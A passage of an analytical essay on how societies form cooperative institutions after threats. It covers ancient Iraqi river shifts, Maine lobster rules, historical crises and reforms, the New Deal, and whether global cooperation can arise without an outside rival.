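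A companion study, *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term*, found the same for broader values. Individualism and traditionalism did not change, while hygiene norms and the perceived threat of disease rose. People also adopted a norm of mask wearing, which had scarcely existed in many places. *Descriptive norms caused increases in mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* followed Americans through 18 rounds of surveys and found that mask norms emerged and then fluctuated during the pandemic. People can adopt a rule within months when it is obviously connected to the danger.

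These findings limit what Gelfand's theory implies about speed, but they don't refute it, because it concerns centuries of repeated threats. Countries' tightness scores from the early 2000s correlate strongly with their scores in 2020 (0.88), so whatever makes a culture strict seems to work slowly. The 2011 comparison can't show how slowly, because it compares present-day differences with past threats without recording when the norms changed. The samples were also far from representative, since they included only city residents, many of them students, and the second survey covered only the first months of the pandemic.

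Andrighetto and colleagues suggest that each threat may strengthen only the norms that help against it, so a society that has faced many kinds of threat ends up strict about many things. This explanation fits the evidence better than a general tightening of norms does. In the month-long game, too, the norm that grew stronger was the one on how much to pay to avoid the loss. If the explanation is right, norms left by older dangers won't necessarily help against a new kind, and people have to work out which behaviour would help before a norm can form around it.

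### From willing people to working institutions

None of these studies measured an institution being built, and their results are hard to extend to whole societies. The war studies compare people within the same society, so they can't detect an effect that everyone shares. Suppose a war makes victims 5 points less cooperative and their neighbours 10 points less cooperative. A survey would find the victims 5 points more cooperative than their neighbours, although both groups had become less so. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparable society without a war to measure the total effect against.

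A small increase in goodwill also leaves the free-rider problem largely unsolved. Each farmer on the shared canal would still gain 0.8 units by keeping back grain, and someone would still have to collect the fine. But more cooperative people may be better at setting up enforcement. Bauer and colleagues cite a finding by Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld that Ethiopian communities with more cooperative members, as measured in games, monitored their forests more energetically and managed them better. Bauer and colleagues think a shock that suddenly increased the number of such people might help a village build institutions, but they concede that few studies have tested the link between games and real institutions.

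After 2002, Sierra Leone had years of economic growth and peaceful changes of government, but its recovery began with a large deployment of British and United Nations troops. In a randomised trial there, generous aid to villages raised incomes without changing how people cooperated or took part in meetings. War victims' greater willingness to help their neighbours may have contributed to the recovery, but the data can't separate its effect from those of the troops, the aid and the end of the fighting.

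The timing of goodwill may matter more than its size. If people cooperate readily while they are afraid and stop soon afterwards, institutions have to be ready before the fear passes, as the village courts were when the Enga tired of war. Based on their game, Szekely and colleagues similarly recommend adding a way to punish free-riders once the danger recedes, because the norm begins to weaken then.

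## How quickly have societies built institutions after ecological shocks?

People have built new institutions in response to lost rivers and shrinking fish stocks, but rarely as fast as Prussia or Japan rebuilt their armies. Where good dates survive, the institutions came about twenty to forty years after the shock, and in some places people used up the resource before they built one. An ecological shock usually brings no enemy to unite against, and people can often move away instead.

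### A river moves in ancient Iraq

The best evidence that an ecological shock caused people to form new institutions comes from southern Iraq, where the main rivers have changed course six times in the past 7,000 years. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) studies the first of these shifts, around 2850 BCE. Hardly any rain falls there, so farmers depended on the river, which ran slightly above the plain between banks of its own sediment. When heavy rain in Turkey and Syria sent a surge downstream, the water could break through a bank and form a new channel within weeks, typically 30 to 40 kilometres away. Only farmers downstream of the break lost their water.

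A farmer beside a river can dig a short ditch alone, but a farmer 30 kilometres away needs a long canal across the land of several communities, each tempted to free-ride on the others' work. Farmers who need such a canal have a reason to pay a government to coordinate the work. If this kind of cooperation produced the first governments, they should have appeared where the river had shifted away. A rival theory, which goes back to Marx and Engels, holds that elites set up governments to take wealth from everyone else. In that case, the first governments should have appeared where the river still ran, because crops still grew there.

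Allen and his co-authors divided the plain into squares of five kilometres a side and followed 932 of them through five archaeological periods between 3900 and 2700 BCE. They then calculated

effect = (change where the river left) − (change where access to water stayed the same)

The subtraction removes anything that affected the whole plain equally, such as the drying climate.

| Outcome | Increase where the river left | Average over all five periods |
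|---|---|---|
| Square belongs to a state | 14 percentage points | 6% |
| Canal within 5 km | 12 points | 28% |
| Nearest city has a defensive wall | 11 points | 14% |
| Nearest city has clay tablets, mostly records of tribute | 21 points | 19% |
| Temples, palaces and ziggurats in the nearest city | 0.44 more | 0.70 |

New states account for nearly all of the first result. Before the shift, five cities in the area had administrative buildings. By 2700 BCE three of the five no longer governed anyone, and new states had formed around Nippur, Umma and three other cities. The two groups of squares had followed similar paths before the river moved, so the farmers who lost their water were probably not already on the way to forming states. Squares that gained a river became less likely to belong to a state.

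The farmers built their new governments on existing lineages, the large kin groups in which most people had lived since about 6000 BCE. Lineages already settled their own disputes and organised their own small canals. Under the new governments, the head of the leading lineage, whose title was *lugal* ("big man"), worked through the heads of the other lineages, who supplied the labour and the tribute.

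Even so, many people who lost the river did not form a state. The effect was 18 points where the population had been dense and 3 points where it had been sparse. It was 22 points where one canal could serve a line of villages, and about zero where each village would have needed its own. Allen and colleagues think that moving away or taking up herding was usually easier, which would help explain why people so rarely founded states.

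The design is much better at showing cause than at measuring speed. The period that contains the shift runs from 2900 to 2700 BCE, so the states could have taken up to 150 years to form. A state that formed in 2890, before the river moved, would also count as a response to it. The calculation uses 932 squares but depends on a single shift and five new states. War may also have contributed, since the number of cities with defensive walls rose from one before the shift to nine afterwards.

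Turchin and colleagues found that irrigation did not help predict the growth of polities across the world. This is compatible with the Iraqi result, because the Iraqi states were cities with some surrounding countryside, and neighbouring towns may need a government to share a canal but not one as large as an empire.

Rivers moved five more times, mostly under established states, and squares that lost water under those states became 10 percentage points more likely to have a canal. Rulers therefore kept responding to lost water, but cooperation could also weaken when a shock eased. *The Origins of Political Institutions*, a study of Bronze Age Mesopotamia, links harsher climate to more cooperation between palace and temple elites. In the milder period from 2550 to 2350 BCE, the palace had less need to share power with the temple. Many other causes could explain a correlation over such long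 periods, but it is consistent with the experiments in which people paid less to prevent a disaster once the risk fell.

### Similar droughts, different outcomes

Many societies have faced the same bad weather with very different results. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than 150 past crises and finds no regular link between climate and collapse. Drought may have helped destroy the Maya cities, yet other Mesoamerican towns thrived in the same conditions. The Mughal empire, Ptolemaic Egypt and medieval Japan all survived severe droughts. The Tang dynasty in China and the Romanovs in Russia fell without any major environmental stress.

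Hoyer and his co-authors think the outcome depends on how well a society can act together when the stress arrives. Falling living standards, rivalry within a growing elite and state debt all reduce that ability, and they build up over decades or centuries. Crises have rarely ended in reforms that left many people better off. More often, those in power defended the existing system and made the crisis worse.

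Throughout the eighteenth century, officials in Qing China used state granaries to feed people after bad harvests, and several serious droughts and famines passed without much turmoil. By the nineteenth century, the granaries had decayed through corruption and lack of support. Population growth had also left farmers with less land, and many educated men could not find official posts. Droughts and famines were about as bad as before, but unrest rose sharply, and the Taiping rebellion of 1850–64 became one of the bloodiest civil wars in history.

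The Ottoman empire kept its institutions running through its most severe drought on record, in the 1590s, as well as rebellions, epidemics and foreign wars. Parts of Anatolia lost half of their people or more between the 1580s and the 1630s, but the state survived. Hoyer and his co-authors give much of the credit to irrigation works and a system for distributing food and other supplies, which officials maintained until conditions improved.

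Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico, dominated its valley for more than a thousand years from about 500 BCE. Its early inhabitants shared temples and plazas, and the houses of the rich were not much larger than those of the poor. By the ninth century CE, elite houses had become much larger and people were leaving. Many seem to have left to escape the growing inequality. Drought can't be the whole reason, because some of them settled in even drier parts of the valley. In a comparison of 26 Mesoamerican settlements, those with more shared public space and infrastructure stayed at their height for longer.

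These cases make it hard to believe that weather alone decides the outcome, but they are weaker evidence that social cohesion does. The Ottoman state is judged cohesive partly because it put down the rebellions, so its survival is used as evidence of the cohesion that is supposed to explain that survival. Hoyer and colleagues also chose the three cases to illustrate their argument, and they say that work on measuring the size of these effects is still under way. They do not date the building of the Ottoman waterworks or the Chinese granaries, so "decades to centuries" describes how slowly pressures build up more than how long people need to create an institution.

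Their account does fit southern Iraq. New governments appeared there within 150 years after the river moved, but the lineages that made them possible were some 3,000 years older.

### Lobster gangs in Maine

Smaller communities have left records of the year their rules began. Lobster fishers on the coast of Maine, in the United States, belong to harbour gangs, usually of eight to fifty boats. Anyone with a state licence may legally set traps, but in practice they need the local gang's acceptance. Gangs illegally cut the lines of intruders' traps, and the intruders often retaliate.

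*Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, by Timothy Waring and James Acheson, traces the history of these territories and the rules that followed. In the nineteenth century, families fished the waters next to their own land. The gangs emerged around 1900, when the harbours had become too crowded for this, and boat engines brought neighbouring gangs into conflict in the 1920s. A gang that keeps outsiders away can throw back small lobsters and expect to catch them the next year, because lobsters don't travel far.

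Members still competed with one another after keeping outsiders away. If one fisher sets more traps, the others have to do the same to keep their share, and soon everyone is working harder for about the same catch. From the 1950s, many fishers wanted a limit on traps, but those in the north-east of the state wanted 400 each and those in the south wanted 1,600. Bills to set a single limit failed in 17 consecutive legislatures.

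| Rule | First sought | Adopted | Delay | Did it pay to comply alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum size of lobster, whole state | 1905 | 1933 | 28 years | No |
| Trap limits on four islands | 1950s | 1970s | About 20 years | No |
| Trap limits along the whole coast | 1950s | 1995–98 | About 40 years | No |
| Escape holes for small lobsters | Unknown | 1978 | Unknown, but the law passed easily | Yes |

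The escape holes saved fishers the work of sorting out undersized lobsters, and some who discovered this kept it secret from their rivals. Another conservation rule, notching the tail of an egg-bearing female so that nobody may sell her, was so small a burden that fishers adopted it voluntarily. Rules that created a free-rider problem took longer. Even a steep fall in catches in 1919 did not settle the argument over lobster sizes. The size law passed only after competition from Canada and the Depression had driven nearly a third of the fishers out of the trade between 1928 and 1932.

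Four islands bypassed the deadlock over trap limits by setting their own in the 1970s. Their close-knit gangs restricted membership and already defended sharp boundaries. The three islands with few fishers found setting limits fairly easy, while the larger Swan's Island had more trouble. In 1984 Swan's Island persuaded the state to turn its territory into a legal conservation zone, and Monhegan did the same in 1998 after a conflict in which somebody sank one of its boats.

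In 1995 the state divided the coast into seven zones. Each zone elected a council that could propose its own trap limit, which became law if two thirds of the voters agreed. Within three years, all seven zones had limits of between 600 and 800 traps. Setting up this system had taken about forty years, mostly spent trying to get different regions to accept the same limit.

Waring and Acheson interpret this history as cultural group selection, mainly through gangs copying one another, though they acknowledge having few well-documented cases of this. They also attribute the large catches partly to favourable ecological conditions, so the rules may explain only part of the catches' size.

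### When the resource runs out first

How long people have to agree on rules depends on how heavily they are using the resource. Suppose a forest can hold 1,000 trees and regrows by

growth per year = 0.2 × B × (1 − B / 1,000)

where B is the number of trees standing. Growth is greatest when the forest is half full, at 0.2 × 500 × 0.5 = 50 trees a year. Any steady harvest above 50 eventually destroys the forest. The numbers are invented, but the equation is a standard one in the study of fisheries and forests.

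| Trees cut per year | Years until a full forest is gone | Years left once half the trees are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51 | 26 |
| 100 | 16 | 8 |
| 200 | 6 | 3 |

The last column matters most because nobody has much reason to propose a limit until the forest is half empty. Up to that point, thinning the forest speeds up regrowth, so heavy cutting does the village no lasting harm. If people start to negotiate only when growth begins to fall, villagers who cut 60 trees a year have a generation to reach agreement, while those who cut 200 have three years. In practice, harvests usually shrink as a resource gets scarcer, which gives people more time but leaves them with a depleted stock.

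Like the heavily cut forest, Maine's sea urchins were depleted. In the mid-1980s they were abundant and hardly anyone harvested them. Harvesting took off in the late 1980s, when distant buyers began to pay well, and landings peaked in 1993 before a long decline. The state and the harvesters then set up a system to manage the fishery jointly, but Johnson et al. (2013) report that it failed to sustain the urchins, and more than twenty years after the peak the stock had not recovered. By then, lobster territories had existed on the same coast, under the same state government, for about ninety years.

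The urchin boom took about six years to peak, much less time than lobster fishers needed to agree on any measure that cost them money. In *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006) warn that fishers in any sea can deplete a stock faster than regulators can respond. They call the fishers who do this roving bandits. The University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of "Roving Bandits" to Local Fisheries* explains that such crews have no stake in the long-term health of any one place. The marine biologist Robert Steneck, one of Berkes's co-authors, told the university that Maine's urchins were an excellent example of the damage that follows without local controls.

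The joint management system also worked at the wrong scale. Urchins live in small patches, while the rules applied to long stretches of coast. A harvester who spared one patch could not be sure of finding the urchins there later, and managers could learn little from regional averages about which patches were failing.

On Pemba, an island in Tanzania, a programme to reduce carbon emissions from deforestation began in 2010 to give 18 districts legal control of their forests, including the right to decide who could cut wood and how much. By 2015 or 2016, communities outside the programme were complaining that people from those districts came to cut their trees instead, and they asked the government for the same rights.

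Researchers who had worked on Pemba turned this into a computer simulation of a hundred villages, each with its own forest. Villagers could pay for patrols to keep outsiders out and, separately, for enforcing a harvest limit on fellow villagers. They copied people who earned more, sometimes from other villages. Harvest limits took hold only after patrols did, because without patrols the trees a village saved went to outsiders. Patrols took hold only if the patrollers could keep the wood they confiscated, much as the Nepalese villagers could milk an impounded cow.

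Patrollers earn the most while the forest is still rich. If trees become too scarce, confiscated wood no longer covers the cost of patrolling, so a village that waits too long may lose the means of protecting what is left. The simulation doesn't run in calendar years, and limits spread well only when people learned a good deal from other villages, which may be realistic on a small island but not everywhere. *Cultural Group Selection of Sustainable Institutions* describes a similar simulation in which most populations collapsed and the survivors relied on clearly marked groups with exclusive use of a resource. Maine's lobster fishers likewise had gang territories first, from about 1900, and trap limits from the 1970s.

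### Notice, visible damage and older institutions

A long warning did not guarantee a quick response. Iraqi farmers lost their river within weeks, and some of them formed states within 150 years. Maine lobster fishers discussed trap limits for about forty years before the whole coast had them. Time helped only when people were close to agreeing on what to do, and the early Maine bills would have set a single trap limit that suited nobody.

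It also mattered whether people could see the damage. A dry riverbed is obvious, and a fisher who hauls traps in the same bay every week notices when small lobsters or egg-bearing females become rare. Urchin harvesters who moved from patch to patch had much less chance to notice a decline. Wilson, Acheson and Johnson (2013), who compared lobster, urchin and groundfish fisheries, stress that knowledge of a complex environment is valuable but hard to acquire. A crew that plans to leave has little reason to make the effort.

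The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is that the successful groups had existing arrangements to adapt. Iraqi lineages became the parts of a state, and Maine's officials deliberately drew lobster zone boundaries along lines the gangs already defended. The urchin harvesters had no territories to build on. The Qing had granaries but let them decay, and could not restore them in time in the nineteenth century. There are too few cases to establish this pattern as a general rule, and survivorship bias affects these records too.

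An older institution can also be poorly suited to a new shock. Over a century, Maine's harbour gangs learned to control who fishes and with how many traps, but they cannot control the temperature of the sea. Maine's income from lobsters has risen by nearly 400 per cent since 1985, and lobsters now make up over 80 per cent of the value of the state's catch. Steneck et al. call this success "a gilded trap", because a coast that depends on one species has few alternatives if that species declines. In southern New England, disease and warmer water cut the number of lobsters by more than 70 per cent.

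## How often have economic and political crises ended in reform?

A society can also fall into crisis without an invasion or a drought, as wages drop, rival politicians turn on one another, the treasury empties and crowds take to the streets. Most crises that historians have catalogued seem to have ended without reforms that gave ordinary people more rights or a better living. In the best-known successes, people usually pressed for change for decades before the decisive reform came.

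### How the pressure builds

The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed structural-demographic theory in the 1980s to explain revolutions, and Turchin and his colleagues have since applied it to many more societies. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. After a long period of growth, the population starts to outgrow the economy. More people compete for work, so wages fall, which hurts most people but enriches those who own land and businesses. Rich families multiply, and so do educated people who hope to join them, while the number of senior posts hardly changes. In the theory, this is known as elite overproduction. Disappointed candidates can lead a protest movement because they have education and contacts that poor people often lack. Meanwhile the rich use their influence to keep their taxes low, so the state runs short of money just when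 it needs more to relieve hardship or keep order.

Goldstone combined the three pressures into one index of political stress by multiplying them:

stress = popular hardship × elite competition × state money trouble

Suppose each of the three pressures is 1 in a calm decade, and stress is their product. If all three rise by half, stress reaches 1.5³, or about 3.4. If the state's finances stay healthy and only the other two rise by half, it reaches 2.25. A solvent state therefore has a much better chance of getting through a period of poverty and elite rivalry.

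Turchin used the theory in 2010 to forecast turmoil in rich countries around 2020. It was meant to explain when a crisis becomes likely, not how one ends. Hoyer and his co-authors compare crises to a ginkgo leaf, in which similar causes are the narrow stem and the varied outcomes are the broad fan.

### What followed 168 crises

Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) built a database of crises on top of Seshat for *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*. According to *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, FJehn's (2024) blog review of an earlier draft, the team asked historians and searched the literature for periods when unrest and institutional failure seemed worse than in the previous fifty years or so. They found 250 cases, from city states to world empires, and kept the 168 with enough evidence to analyse. The cases run from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century.

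The coders look for 15 kinds of damage in each crisis, including population loss, epidemics, uprisings, revolution, civil war, foreign conquest, the break-up of the state, the murder or removal of a ruler, and the ruin or killing of elites. They also look for changes that might count as reform in six areas: the constitution, working conditions, slavery and other unfree labour, voting rights, public goods and religion.

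According to FJehn, the median crisis lasted 22 years, but some lasted less than a year and others more than two centuries. About half involved a civil war and about 5 per cent some kind of collapse. France's religious wars in the late sixteenth century were among the most severe, with more than 3 million dead, a murdered king and the fall of the dynasty. The Phoenician ports, by contrast, came through the collapse at the end of the Bronze Age almost unharmed.

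Knowing one outcome of a crisis does not help much in predicting the others. In a 2024 draft, Hoyer and colleagues also tested whether a society's territory, religion, administration or date could predict a crisis's outcome, and none helped much. Crises were as likely to be severe in 1850 as in 1000 BCE, so whatever societies learned about government in between did not make their crises milder.

FJehn reports that the large majority of crises did not lead to reform. Reform followed 65 per cent of the crises that included a revolution and 23 per cent of the others. This difference is partly a matter of definition. The database counts something as a revolution only if a mass movement tried to overthrow the government and create new institutions, and successful rebels normally write a new constitution, which counts as a reform. Worse crises did not lead to more reform, even among those that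 included a revolution. Smaller states with simpler administrations reformed more often, perhaps because fewer officials could obstruct it.

These percentages are less reliable than they look, because coders often cannot tell whether a reform took place. Seven of the first nine crises in Seshat's own list, including the fall of Tiwanaku in the Andes and the end of the Classic Maya cities, are coded "unknown" for all six kinds of reform. Most of those nine societies are known through archaeology, and later cases have better records. But counting an unknown as "no reform" makes reform look rarer than it was. Treating unknowns as absences also led to the retraction of the paper on moralising gods. Cahokia, a large town near modern St Louis abandoned in the thirteenth century, has the opposite problem. It is coded as having no change to its constitution or the right to vote, although its people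 had no writing that could confirm this.

The choice of cases probably also makes reform look rarer. Historians remember crises for the damage they did, so a crisis that a government eased early may be missing from the list. *State Crisis Theory* (Hartley 2024) also includes entrenchment, alongside reform, breakdown and collapse, as a way for a state crisis to end. An old order that entrenches itself may look much the same in the records as one that never faced a crisis.

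### Four crises that ended in reform

*Crises Averted* examines four societies that showed signs of serious trouble but avoided the worst outcomes. The dates below run from an early outbreak of unrest to the reform that did most to settle the dispute.

| Society | Early unrest | Decisive reform | Years | How long the settlement lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 494 BCE, plebeians leave the city | 287 BCE, plebeian assembly can make law for everyone | 207 | 154 years, until political killings began in 133 BCE |
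| Britain | 1819, Peterloo | 1867, many urban working men can vote | 48 | Parliament has extended it since |
| Russia | 1825, army officers revolt | 1861, end of serfdom | 36 | 44 years, until the revolution of 1905 |
| United States | 1877, national railway strikes | 1935, legal right to join a union and bargain | 58 | About 40 years, though the law still exists |

The delays in the table depend heavily on which events are counted. Hoyer and his co-authors start the Russian crisis with Alexander II's accession in 1855 and the American one in 1914, which would cut the delays to 6 and 21 years. For Britain, counting to the first Reform Act in 1832 would give 13 years, and counting to 1918, when nearly all men could vote, would give 99. The paper's abstract also wrongly places the American case a century too late, and its text wrongly dates the 1935 labour law to 1933.

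Rome's plebeians were the citizens outside a closed group of leading families, the patricians. Many were in debt to patricians, who could take defaulters into bondage, and debts grew while farmers were away at war. In 494 BCE a crowd of plebeians left the city and occupied a hill to the north. They won their own officials, the tribunes, almost at once. Further reforms followed over the next two centuries. Rome had a written law code by about 450, opened its highest office to plebeians in 367 and ended most debt bondage in 326. The Hortensian law of 287 made the decisions of the plebeian assembly binding on everyone. The earliest of these dates come from authors who lived centuries later. By 133 BCE the rich had taken over much of the land meant for citizen farmers. The settlement held until that year, when a group of senators killed Tiberius Gracchus, a tribune who wanted to redistribute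 public land, and a century of civil violence followed.

At Peterloo in 1819, cavalry charged a crowd in Manchester that was demanding the vote. The Reform Act of 1832 enfranchised smaller property owners but left out nearly all workers. Hoyer and colleagues also list the Poor Law of 1834 as a reform that attempted to give more support to people without work. In practice, many of them had to enter workhouses to get any help. Anger about this fed the movement behind the People's Charter of 1838, which demanded the vote for all men and a secret ballot. Parliament rejected the Chartists' petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, but it repealed the tariffs on imported grain in 1846 and gave the vote to many urban working men in 1867, nearly twenty years after the last big petition. Women did not get the vote on the same terms as men until 1928.

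Russia reformed fastest, at least counting from its defeat in the Crimean War in 1856. Alexander II decided to abolish serfdom, and five years after the war he freed more than 20 million people. As in Prussia half a century earlier, the peasants had to pay for it, in instalments they owed the state for decades, and many ended up with less or poorer land than before. Landlords lost out too, and the number of noble estates fell by 8.4 per cent between 1862 and 1877. Alexander set up elected local councils and independent courts in 1864, but the state had too little money for large public programmes. Revolutionaries killed him in 1881, and his successor reversed some of the reforms. Hoyer and his co-authors wonder whether the crisis was only postponed.

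The American case followed rapid industrial growth that left many workers with long hours, dangerous jobs and hardly any legal protection. Railway strikes in 1877 ended with troops firing on crowds, and similar clashes recurred for forty years. President Theodore Roosevelt broke with custom in 1902 by mediating in a coal strike instead of just sending soldiers. In 1908 Congress let injured railway workers claim compensation, and a federal income tax followed in 1913. Workers' wages had started to catch up with the rest of the economy in the first years of the century, before the American crisis begins in Hoyer and colleagues' dating. They date the end of the settlement to the 1970s and 1980s, when Congress loosened the rules on banking and finance and inequality rose again.

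### Foresight, fear or conquest

Hoyer and his co-authors offer a hopeful and a pessimistic reading of these cases. In the hopeful one, enough powerful people saw the danger and gave up some wealth and privilege to avoid it, which they call "future thinking". In the pessimistic one, the reformers had advantages that most societies lack. All four states had expanded by conquest in the decades before. Rome gave poor citizens farms on its neighbours' land, and Britain paid for some of its poor to go to Australia, with catastrophic results for the people already living there. Foreign enemies also gave Rome's patricians a reason to keep their soldiers loyal.

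Conquest cannot be the whole explanation. France and Spain also had empires, but unlike Britain, both had revolutions. Ireland lost a larger share of its people to emigration than England and still had more political violence. Russia reformed after a defeat, which makes it more like Prussia in 1807 than Rome.

It is hard to tell whether elites who accepted reform acted from foresight or fear. The plebeians won their tribunes after walking out on a city that needed them as soldiers. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) credits John D. Rockefeller Jr, among other American industrialists, with pushing for reform, but he came to support it after a bloody conflict at mines he partly owned in Colorado. He then let his employees elect representatives to talk to managers, within a scheme the company controlled. The law of 1935 banned employers from running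 such bodies, so decisive reform had to remove the most celebrated concession by a far-sighted industrialist. Henry Ford doubled his workers' pay in 1914, but they had been quitting at a very high rate, and he fought unions for most of his life. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote mainly to head off revolution, and these cases look similar.

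Still, many frightened rulers have chosen repression. The 2026 brief contrasts its successful cases with Egypt, where plague arrived in 1347 and the ruling Mamluks spent heavily on monuments instead of relief. Civil war broke out and a sultan was murdered. The Mamluk empire lasted until 1517, although the brief says it collapsed not long after these events. In England, the same plague left too few workers, so wages rose even though parliament tried to hold them down by law in 1351. This makes England a poor example of elite generosity, although its more flexible elite is supposed to have brought workers higher pay and more rights.

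The strength of the state may matter more than the motives of the rich. *When Collapse Wasn't Inevitable*, an article from the researchers' institute, the Complexity Science Hub, stresses the ability to enforce reforms and build on them, which was greatest in Britain and the United States. Tsarist Russia had much less of it, and its settlement ended in revolution after 44 years. But a solvent state also lowers the stress index. *Crises Averted* finds little sign of financial trouble in Rome or Britain, so those societies may have faced a milder crisis from the start, as the paper notes. The researchers do not seem to have settled the British case, because the 2026 brief describes the national debt in the same period as "skyrocketing".

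The authors picked the four cases because they turned out well, so the cases cannot show that reform averted disaster. To test the idea, we would need to know how often societies tried similar reforms and fell apart anyway. The larger database offers a rough check. If reform generally kept crises mild, the crises with the most reform should have been the least severe, but FJehn reports no relationship between reform and severity. However, some severe crises produce reform, for instance through revolution, while some reforms prevent severe crises, and the two effects could cancel out in the data. To separate them, someone would have to record whether each reform came before or after the worst of the violence.

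The cases do show that a large state can change its basic rules without a civil war. Reform tended to come as a long series of measures over several decades, each making the next a little easier. The authors also admit that partial reform may have protected elites from deeper change by calming people down, and that it is not clear a Russian peasant in 1870 was better off for it.

### The New Deal

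The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression, seems to contradict the idea that reform takes decades. Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933, when about a quarter of American workers had no job and banks were closing across the country. Congress passed an emergency banking law five days later. By mid-June it had passed about fifteen major laws, including the Securities Act, which regulated the sale of shares, and the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banking from speculation and insured people's deposits. The National Labor Relations Act, which protected the right to unionise and bargain, became law in July 1935, less than five months after it was introduced in the Senate. The Social Security Act, with its old-age pensions and unemployment insurance, followed in August.

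Nearly all of the New Deal's lasting reforms had been proposed or tried before. Members of Congress had proposed about 150 deposit insurance schemes since the 1880s. Theodore Roosevelt had campaigned for social insurance against old age, sickness and unemployment in his unsuccessful 1912 presidential run. Wisconsin passed its own unemployment insurance law in 1932. The federal government had recognised workers' right to organise during the First World War to keep factories running, and Congress had guaranteed bargaining rights to railway workers in 1926. Strikers had been demanding these rights since before the American Federation of Labor was founded in 1886.

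Experienced reformers were in place as well as ideas. Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labour secretary, had witnessed the 1911 Triangle factory fire in New York, which killed 146 garment workers. She then worked for years on the state's factory laws, and in 1934 she chaired the committee that designed Social Security. When the Depression weakened the opposition, she and others like her had plans that states or agencies had already tried. The labour law's founding time was six years if counted from the crash of 1929, but 58 if counted from the strikes of 1877.

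The part of the programme that Roosevelt's advisers improvised did much worse. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let each industry write its own codes on prices, wages and hours. It also promised workers the right to organise but gave them little means to enforce it. The Supreme Court struck the act down in May 1935. The labour relations act was written partly to repair that failure, and the Court upheld it in 1937 after employers challenged it.

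Acting quickly did not guarantee a good result in 1933. Germany suffered about as badly as the United States in the Depression, and its parliament took only a few weeks that spring to hand its powers to Hitler. Hoyer and colleagues give much of the credit for the different American outcome to earlier reforms, which had narrowed the gap between rich and poor and expanded the federal government. But Germany had strong unions and a welfare state and still became a dictatorship, so a history of social reform cannot have been enough.

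Even the successful laws took a long time to reach everyone. Union membership roughly tripled between 1933 and 1941, but the labour relations act excluded farm and domestic workers, and so did Social Security at first. Southern Democrats, whose votes Roosevelt needed, represented states where most Black workers did farm or domestic work. Congress created the federal minimum wage in 1938 and extended it to many farm workers in 1966 and domestic workers in 1974, so it took at least 36 years to spread.

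## Can cooperation reach the whole world without an outside rival?

The laws Congress passed under Roosevelt covered the whole United States, and officials could enforce them. Nobody has that power over the whole world, and humanity has no outside enemy to give people a reason to create it. If large-scale cooperation arose through competition between groups, humanity as a whole has no rival group to drive cooperation among all people. Some researchers therefore expect global problems to be much harder than any that societies have solved. Yet governments have ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and eradicated smallpox.

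### Only one planet

In 1970 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro rejected the idea that villages formed the first states by agreeing to merge. His reason, quoted in *Sociocultural Systems*, a book on social change, was the "inability of autonomous political units to relinquish their sovereignty" unless something outside forces them to.

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene and may obstruct its global solutions*, extend this doubt to the whole planet. (The Anthropocene is the present period, in which humans dominate the Earth's ecosystems.) In their account, groups that find better ways to exploit their surroundings grow and spread, and larger groups then run into larger environmental problems. Rules for managing a resource come later. Whaling fleets, for instance, existed long before treaties that limited whaling. Their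 argument has four premises:

1. Over the very long run, human societies have adapted mainly through competition and copying between groups, which requires many groups.
2. Looking after the whole planet requires laws, technology and enforcement on the scale of the planet.
3. Societies develop rules for managing a resource only after they have grown to the scale of that resource. Countries fine polluters at home much more heavily than they fine one another.
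4. While many smaller groups compete for the same resources, selection favours the groups that extract more.

Competition between groups therefore won't produce good rules for the planet. That would require many societies, each controlling its own planet, so that some failed and others copied the survivors. "The problem is we have only one patch," they write. In an interview for Nautilus' *Evolution Led Humans into a Trap* (2024), Waring contrasted this with irrigation, where modern canals and reservoirs exist because groups copied and improved on one another's work over a very long time. With the biosphere, he said, people have to succeed on the first attempt, and they can't look at Mars to see what went wrong there.

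The condition for group selection, B/C > (1 − F)/F, leads to the same answer. F is the share of the variation that lies between groups. If the group that benefits is all of humanity, there is only one group, so F is 0 and the right-hand side is infinite. However much a rule would benefit humanity, selection could not spread it if following it put people at any disadvantage. Enforcement can eliminate that disadvantage, but selection would then neither spread the rule nor remove it, so people would have to adopt it for some other reason.

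Competition between countries is also slow. Waring and colleagues estimate that the world has about 200 countries, which last some 250 years each. If 10 per cent of the countries without a useful norm disappeared in each 250-year generation, as in the New Guinea example, the norm would again need 42 generations to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of countries, or more than 10,000 years. Companies turn over much faster. There are some 300 million of them, and they last less than 20 years on average. But big companies with higher revenue emit more carbon, and so do people in richer and healthier countries. Selection among both countries and companies therefore probably favours burning more fossil fuel.

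Waring and colleagues describe two possible futures. In one, societies voluntarily extend their cooperation until they have built global rules. In the other, they fight over shrinking resources, which favours the most aggressive societies and could end in ecological collapse or, in the very distant future, extinction. They think past evolution pushes people towards the second, a reading they call bleak, though they admit nobody has enough evidence to say how realistic it is.

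The argument gives good reason to think that blind competition won't refine global rules, but not that people can't agree on them. Waring and colleagues concede that existing models leave out foresight, and they list the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone, among the global rules that already exist. So they go too far when they write that competition between groups "precludes" such rules. Their practical advice is more moderate. They would start with the most urgent problem, which they think is climate change, because solving it would take far less cooperation than building a global society. Carbon taxes, and tariffs on imports from countries without them, could make competition reward lower emissions.

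### Choosing rules on purpose

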